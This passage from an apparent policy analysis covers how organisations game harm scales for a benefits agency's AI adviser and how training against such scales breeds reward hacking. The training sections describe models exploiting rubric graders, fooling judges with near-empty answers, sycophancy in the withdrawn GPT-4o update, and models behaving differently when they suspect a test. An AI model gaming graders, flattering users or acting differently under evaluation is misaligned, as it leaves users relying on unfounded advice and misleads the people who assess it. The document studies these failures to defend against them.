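A single lenient rater would struggle to do this, because the option's level depends on many claimants. In the trial, 30 of every 100 claimants under option A were at level 2 or higher, and 21 of them would have to move down before the option got a 1. But one ruling about an unclear phrase could move that many. Suppose 22 of the 30 each had two unsupported answers, and said they had looked at a letter for one of those answers. If the project team tells raters that looking at a letter always counts as comparing it with the answer, all 22 drop to level 1. Only 8 in 100 remain at level 2 or higher, so the option gets a 1. The ruling is defensible, and the raters are only following instructions.

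Someone could get the same result by scoring option B harshly. Changing B's autonomy level from 1 to 2 would lower its total to 0.54, below the 0.65 that option A gets when scored honestly.

An organisation could also game the trust scale. Auditors found 84 in 100 of the adviser's answers right, short of the standard of 90. If they accepted six more as "right in substance", the claimants who rely on the answers would no longer count as mistaken. The 40 in 100 who doubt the answers would count as mistaken instead, but because they are fewer than half, option A's trust level would improve from 2 to 1. Its total would rise to 0.74, again above option B's.

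The combined rule's limit makes shading harder. Before the agency could launch option A, someone would also have to lower the forecast chance of reaching level 3 from 25% to 10% on autonomy and from 15% to 10% on trust. The limit gives little protection if the same team produces both the levels and the forecasts.

None of the studies of Local Law 144 or the Canadian assessments found anyone deliberately misstating an AI system's harm level. The closest evidence comes from the ambulance services, which each decided which calls counted as life-threatening. Bevan and Hamblin report that the share of emergency calls in this category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, so much of the variation may have come from honest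 differences in judgement.

### Splitting one deployment into several

The agency scores a claimant's autonomy only if the claimant acted on at least four covered answers during the year. Suppose it replaces its one adviser with four, for housing, disability, childcare and pensions, and assesses each separately. A claimant who acted on one unsupported answer from each would have been at level 3 under the single adviser. Now they have too few answers from any one adviser to get a score, so the same harm no longer appears in the results.

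Local Law 144 leaves room for something similar. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit must cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. An employer could therefore choose the most flattering scope, though this isn't evidence that any employer has. Employers can also pool data with others that use the same tool, so a published audit may contain very little data about the employer's own applicants.

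When an organisation scores its parts separately, one part can also improve its figures in ways that harm another part's work. Some English hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the hospitals' four-hour target. This improved the hospitals' figures but stopped the ambulances from answering other calls.

Leaving out difficult cases has much the same effect as splitting. Since 1989, New York State has published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted rate of any state. Critics argue that publication gives surgeons a reason to turn away the most complicated patients, and researchers still dispute how much patients gained. The benefits agency could send confused claimants to staff before those claimants had acted on four of the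 adviser's answers. This might be good service, but it would remove the people most likely to raise option A's score.

### Stopping just under a threshold

In one English ambulance service, inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that staff had "corrected" response times of over eight minutes to under eight. They then examined the records of every service in England. Without interference, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly as the time gets longer. In some services, the number rose sharply just before eight minutes and dropped just after.

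To test these jumps, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls that ambulances reached in 7:01 to 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number reached in 8:01 to 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. If the line predicts 300 calls and there are only 180 in the records, about 120 are missing. In most of the services with a significant jump, the recorded number was outside the prediction's 95% confidence range.

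About a third of the services had corrected times in this way. One other service had a peak at every minute, not just at eight, because staff had rounded the times they entered by hand. This was poor record-keeping rather than gaming, and anyone who checked only the eight-minute mark might have confused the two.

The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Most of the improvement in recorded times therefore seems to have been real. But the estimate doesn't cover staff putting calls in a convenient category, which Bevan and Hamblin consider the more troubling problem.

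New York City's law sets no minimum for employers, but under a federal rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.8. Suppose another 10 applicants did not give their sex and did not advance. If all 10 were women, the women's rate falls to 40 out of 110, and the ratio to 0.73.

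Missing data of this kind could hide many low ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each published ratio could fall if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question. On this extreme assumption, 70% could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if these applicants resembled the rest. Some audits therefore establish little, but the calculation doesn't show that anyone left out data on purpose.

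The evidence that employers publish only good results is mixed. In the first 13 distinct reports, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. In the later, larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers do publish unfavourable numbers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios.

### Changing the scale after a bad result

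When the Welsh ambulance service failed to meet the 75% target, the government lowered the interim target to 65% in 2004 and to 60% in 2005. The service missed those too. A lower target can be a sensible step towards a distant goal, but a reader who saw only the latest one would think the service was much closer to success than it was.

In New York, some employers and auditors made this kind of comparison harder. Gerchick and colleagues noticed some of them posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. Wright and colleagues found an employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

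At the benefits agency, an option gets the highest level that at least 10 in 100 claimants reach. After a bad result, someone might propose raising that threshold to one in three, with the reasonable-sounding argument that a scale should describe what is common. Option A's autonomy level would then fall from 2 to 1 and option B's from 1 to 0. Both options would score better, but A would win by 0.81 to 0.74.

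### Countermeasures and their costs

No single safeguard covers every step, and each takes time or gives something up.

| Form of gaming | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a harm out | Publish the reason for dropping each harm, and let a claimants' group add one | Work on harms that turn out not to matter |
| Setting the top level out of reach | Fix the anchors before scoring, explain how an option could cause the worst one, and ask for weights again if the range changes | An unforeseen harm may fit no level |
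| Choosing friendly raters | Have someone outside the project choose and pay the raters, and hide the option from them | Staff time to edit files; raters lose useful context |
| Shading | Publish anonymised reasons for each level, and log every ruling on an unclear phrase | Slower scoring, and some risk to claimants' privacy |
| Splitting a deployment | Score together all systems that serve the same purpose | Small changes wait for a larger assessment |
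| Stopping under a threshold | Have a second rater check cases on both sides of it | More raters' time, mostly on honest scores |
| Changing the scale | Keep old versions public, and score the same data on both | Double scoring, which may discourage real improvements |

Some of these checks would take a modest amount of time. If the trial had 200 claimants under option A, 60 would be at level 1 and 48 at level 2. Checking all 108 files at half an hour each would take 54 hours. The second rater should check both groups, because checking only the level 2 files could only move people down or leave them where they are.

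One audit is not enough to stop gaming. Wiltshire's ambulance service was among the worst offenders in the inspectors' original investigation. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, its control room staff were still altering records. They changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Auditors later blamed pressure on managers, whose jobs depended on the targets, combined with data that were easy to change. The benefits agency should record every change to a score and who made it.

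Old results also need to be stored outside the organisation that produced them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository run by the enforcement agency and keep earlier versions online. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows a department to change a project's impact level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. Critics can then compare the new assessment with the old one, as long as both remain public.

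Rules also need enforcement. Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 relied on complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. The city's consumer and worker protection department has since gained staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigates.

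Using several measures of one harm makes it harder to improve a score without reducing the harm. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart as well as how fast they arrive. If arrivals get faster and no more hearts restart, someone should ask how the times improved. The benefits agency could compare its autonomy scores with the results of the planted-error test. If option A moved from level 2 to level 1 while volunteers accepted as many wrong answers as before, the new level would look doubtful. Greenberg and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that measurement trees may reduce gaming because they show each part of a score.

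Adding more measures won't end gaming. Bevan and Hamblin cite a theoretical model in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion. Extra measures also give the agency more results to choose from, so it should decide in advance which ones count and what it will do if the results conflict.

Comparing forecasts with what happens after launch can expose optimism that raters and forecasters share. A single surprise proves little, because an outcome with a 10% chance sometimes occurs. But if forecasters gave 20 unrelated deployments a 10% chance each of reaching level 3, and seven did, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because accurate forecasts would lead to seven or more only about once in 400 such sets. One agency may never launch 20 advisers, so several would have to share their records. The comparison also comes too late for the first claimants, and it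 can't test forecasts for options that the agency rejected.

### Whether scoring legitimises a decision already made

Some critics think careful scoring can make things worse by lending respectability to a deployment the organisation has already decided on. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about Canada's register of AI systems. Its entries describe technical capabilities and efficiency, but tend to leave out how staff use their discretion, what training they need and how they handle uncertainty. The researchers warn that such registers may become a "performative compliance exercise" that lets people see a system but not contest it. They studied the entries, not the departments' decisions, so their evidence is stronger on what the public can't learn than on why departments deploy systems.

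Suppliers have made claims about Local Law 144 audits that fit the criticism. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of the audit did not include the number of applicants in each group.

Wright and colleagues partly defend the law. They think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause, record results and discuss whether they need these tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one of only 26 employers that replied, and that employer still used the tools elsewhere.

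In a controlled experiment based on a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, those whose results became public made significantly more effort to improve than hospitals that received a private report or none. Managers acted because they feared for their hospitals' reputations. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measure nobody has reason to game would probably be too weak to change anything, so designers should plan for gaming from the start.

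This reply works only if a bad score can still change the decision. Canada's 2023 amendments require departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before a system launches, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). By then a department may already have paid for the system and trained its staff. The benefits agency should buy no more than a trial until it has scored all three options, and should announce beforehand which scores would stop the purchase. If it has already committed to option A, it can still use the scale to monitor harm, but it shouldn't tell claimants that the scores informed its choice.

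## How training an AI system against a scale spoils it

People game a scale one ruling or one altered record at a time. Training can have the same effect automatically, without anyone intending it. If the benefits agency's supplier uses a score to train the adviser, or to choose between versions of it, Goodhart's law applies as it did to ambulance times. The score can improve while claimants rely on unfounded answers as often as before.

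### How a phrase replaces the behaviour

The agency's autonomy scale covers a year of a claimant's decisions, so it is far too slow to use in training. The supplier would need a quick proxy, such as a language model that scores each of the adviser's replies 1 if it helps the claimant decide and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose this rater looks for phrases such as "what do you think?", because careful replies often contain them.

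In reinforcement learning, the adviser writes several replies to the same question, the rater scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a claimant asks whether to appeal, and the adviser writes eight replies. Six only tell her to drop it, and score 0. One explains the reason given in her decision letter, the deadline and what she would have to show, and scores 1. The last tells her to drop it, adds "What do you think?", and also scores 1.

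Training at first favours both of these replies equally. But a good explanation needs the right facts about each case, and the rater will sometimes fail to recognise a good explanation, while the phrase can be added to the end of any reply. If the rater credits 70% of good explanations and 95% of replies with the phrase, the phrase gradually replaces the explanations, until nearly every reply ends with it and the average score is close to 1. A claimant who answers "I suppose you're right" still has no good reason to rely on the advice. If the agency accepted these scores in place of interviews, option A could move from level 2 to level 1, enough to put it ahead of option B.

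Selection can have the same effect without further training. A supplier that builds 20 versions and submits the highest-scoring one will tend to submit the one that uses the phrase most.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade whether replies supported or resisted disempowerment. Its instructions gave "What do you think is the right path?" as an example of preserving autonomy. The grader sometimes graded two replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". This made the measurements noisier, but if the grader had been used in training, it would have rewarded the model for adding such phrases.

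### Users approve of replies that may disempower them

Training on users' approval instead may reward the harm itself. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

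The share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. This is unsurprising, since those signs often included regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave above-average ratings, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. A system trained on approval would therefore get no signal from these users that it had misled them.

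The evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Timing may also explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.6% in the last, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when users approved of more conversations in general.

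Developers often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then took increasingly large groups of these replies and picked the one in each group that the preference model scored highest, which imitates increasingly strong training.

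The share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell substantially. The preference model therefore did not push strongly towards disempowerment, as raw approval might, but it did not reliably push against it, and sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating and then going back to work. The reply that gives orders scored 0.838, compared with −0.139 for the one that hands the choice back. In the three other published examples the gap was smaller, between 0.40 and 0.69. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

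Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval findings may instead reflect a robust desire to defer. This is plausible for the hungry user, who loses little by letting someone else choose lunch, and the agency's definition of autonomy allows reasoned deference. It is less convincing for users who approved of conversations that left them with false beliefs, since few people want to defer to a falsehood. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, so it is a poor training signal on either reading.

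### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

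The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but the episode doesn't show how much damage they would have done alone.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update based on users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over concerns like the testers', even when the metrics looked good.

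The trial with users was a weak check because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the replies. The benefits agency would repeat the mistake if its supplier trained the adviser on satisfaction and the agency then used a satisfaction survey to approve it.

### Models that exploit written rubrics

A written rubric looks harder to exploit than a thumbs-up rating because it lists what a good reply must contain. In rubric-based training, a language model checks the reply against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the reply meets.

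The grader may be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and Yu, 2025) tested language models that grade an answer by comparing it with a correct one. Some marked near-empty answers such as "Thought process:" correct up to 80% of the time.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel to the "what do you think?" rater in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a reply had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They tested each feature on two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

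The model found a shortcut sooner when the feature it exploited was more common in good replies. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting particular words, which were slightly more common in successful replies, at step 116 of training. It began exploiting self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful replies, at step 478. This is a problem for scoring autonomy, because good advisers do ask people what they think, so a model may learn early to exploit such questions.

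A better grader reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a point that the reply only implied.

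Even a strong grader can't make up for what the rubric omits. The three judges compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors and other faults. All the judges were language models and each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

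A rubric for autonomy could easily have the same imbalance. Its writers can list things an adviser should include, such as a question, a link to the source and a reminder that the choice is the claimant's, but they would find it much harder to list every way a reply might discourage someone from checking it.

Asking a language model to write the rubric doesn't remove the risk. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence and had each write a scoring rubric. Another model then read each rubric and tried to write an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. One task was to give an exact probability, which the evidence didn't contain, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The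 rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero, so the answer "0.0%" got 100 points and an honest refusal to give a number got 36.

### Finding loopholes before training

The supplier can look for loopholes before it trains the adviser. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which loophole a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produces a pattern by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The pattern with the highest product was the first one exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The grader's error rate alone identified the first loophole in only six of those runs.

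Suppose the adviser already ends 5% of its replies with an empty "what do you think?", and the rater wrongly credits 60% of these. In a training step with 256 replies, the phrase earns:

256 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 7.7 undeserved rewards

Another phrase, "it's entirely your choice", might fool the rater 95% of the time but appear in only 0.5% of replies. It would be rewarded 1.2 times per step, so the supplier should fix the first phrase before this one.

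Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. Training pushes the model towards a rewarded reply about four and a half times as strongly when one reply in eight earns a reward as when six do, because a single rewarded reply stands out from the group. The adviser would therefore be most likely to learn empty phrases from difficult cases, where claimants most need real help.

The experiments used a small model and mathematics problems, and the researchers had to plant the patterns because the model rarely produced them naturally. In some runs, a second loophole later replaced the first. The supplier can use an audit of this kind to decide where to start, but not to determine when the rater is safe.

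*RubricArmor* (2026) similarly proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. Other methods work during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some criteria at each step so that no single shortcut would always raise the score. On science questions, the score given by a stronger grader fell about 22 points from its peak under ordinary training, and about 16 points when roughly half the criteria were left out at each step.

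### Keeping the decision scale separate

The agency can forbid the supplier from using the autonomy and trust scales, or raters that imitate them, to train the adviser or choose between versions of it. Claimants need the anchors to challenge the scores, so the agency can't keep those secret, but it can withhold the interview questions, test files and planted errors until it has made its decision.

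Repeated attempts also leak information about the test and make it more likely that an unsuitable version will pass by luck. If an unsuitable version has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The agency should limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

The supplier will still need something to train on, and could use *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a public set of tests of how well AI assistants support users' agency. However, one of its tests gives high marks for helping a student without revealing the answer. That suits coursework, but an AI adviser trained on it might withhold a filing deadline from a claimant who only needs the date.

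### Using different raters

A rater that played no part in training can reveal when the training score has stopped measuring quality. Yang and colleagues graded the same medical answers with the training grader and a stronger model from another company. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training grader's kept rising to 72%. If the stronger grader had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. The supplier should stop training when the two scores diverge, but the stronger grader cost 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks.

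Different raters may also share blind spots. Qin and colleagues tested three model setups for checking whether answers were dishonest, using the same 45 rubrics and the same answers written to exploit them. The measured rate of exploitation was 33% with the first setup, 76% with the second and 67% with the third. The other two setups also flagged all 15 answers that the first had flagged, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because every setup used the same answer key.

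The agency should therefore use people as well as models to judge the adviser, and have some of the people assess whole cases without seeing the scale. If they think claimants are worse off while the scores improve, the scale has probably missed something.

### Measuring people after release

Models often identify their situation as a possible test, and may behave differently when they do. A level based only on pre-release tests should therefore be provisional until the agency has results from real claimants.

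Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials and training methods that take account of users' long-term outcomes. The agency could randomly assign offices to options A, B and C, then compare how claimants make decisions over a year. It should judge the options on the interviews and the planted-error test, not on how much claimants like the adviser.

Besides arriving late, the interview results can become training targets. If the supplier trains the adviser to improve them, the adviser may learn to tell claimants "you've checked this against your letter", and some will repeat that to the interviewer whether or not they looked. Interviewers should therefore ask the claimant to point to the relevant line in the letter.
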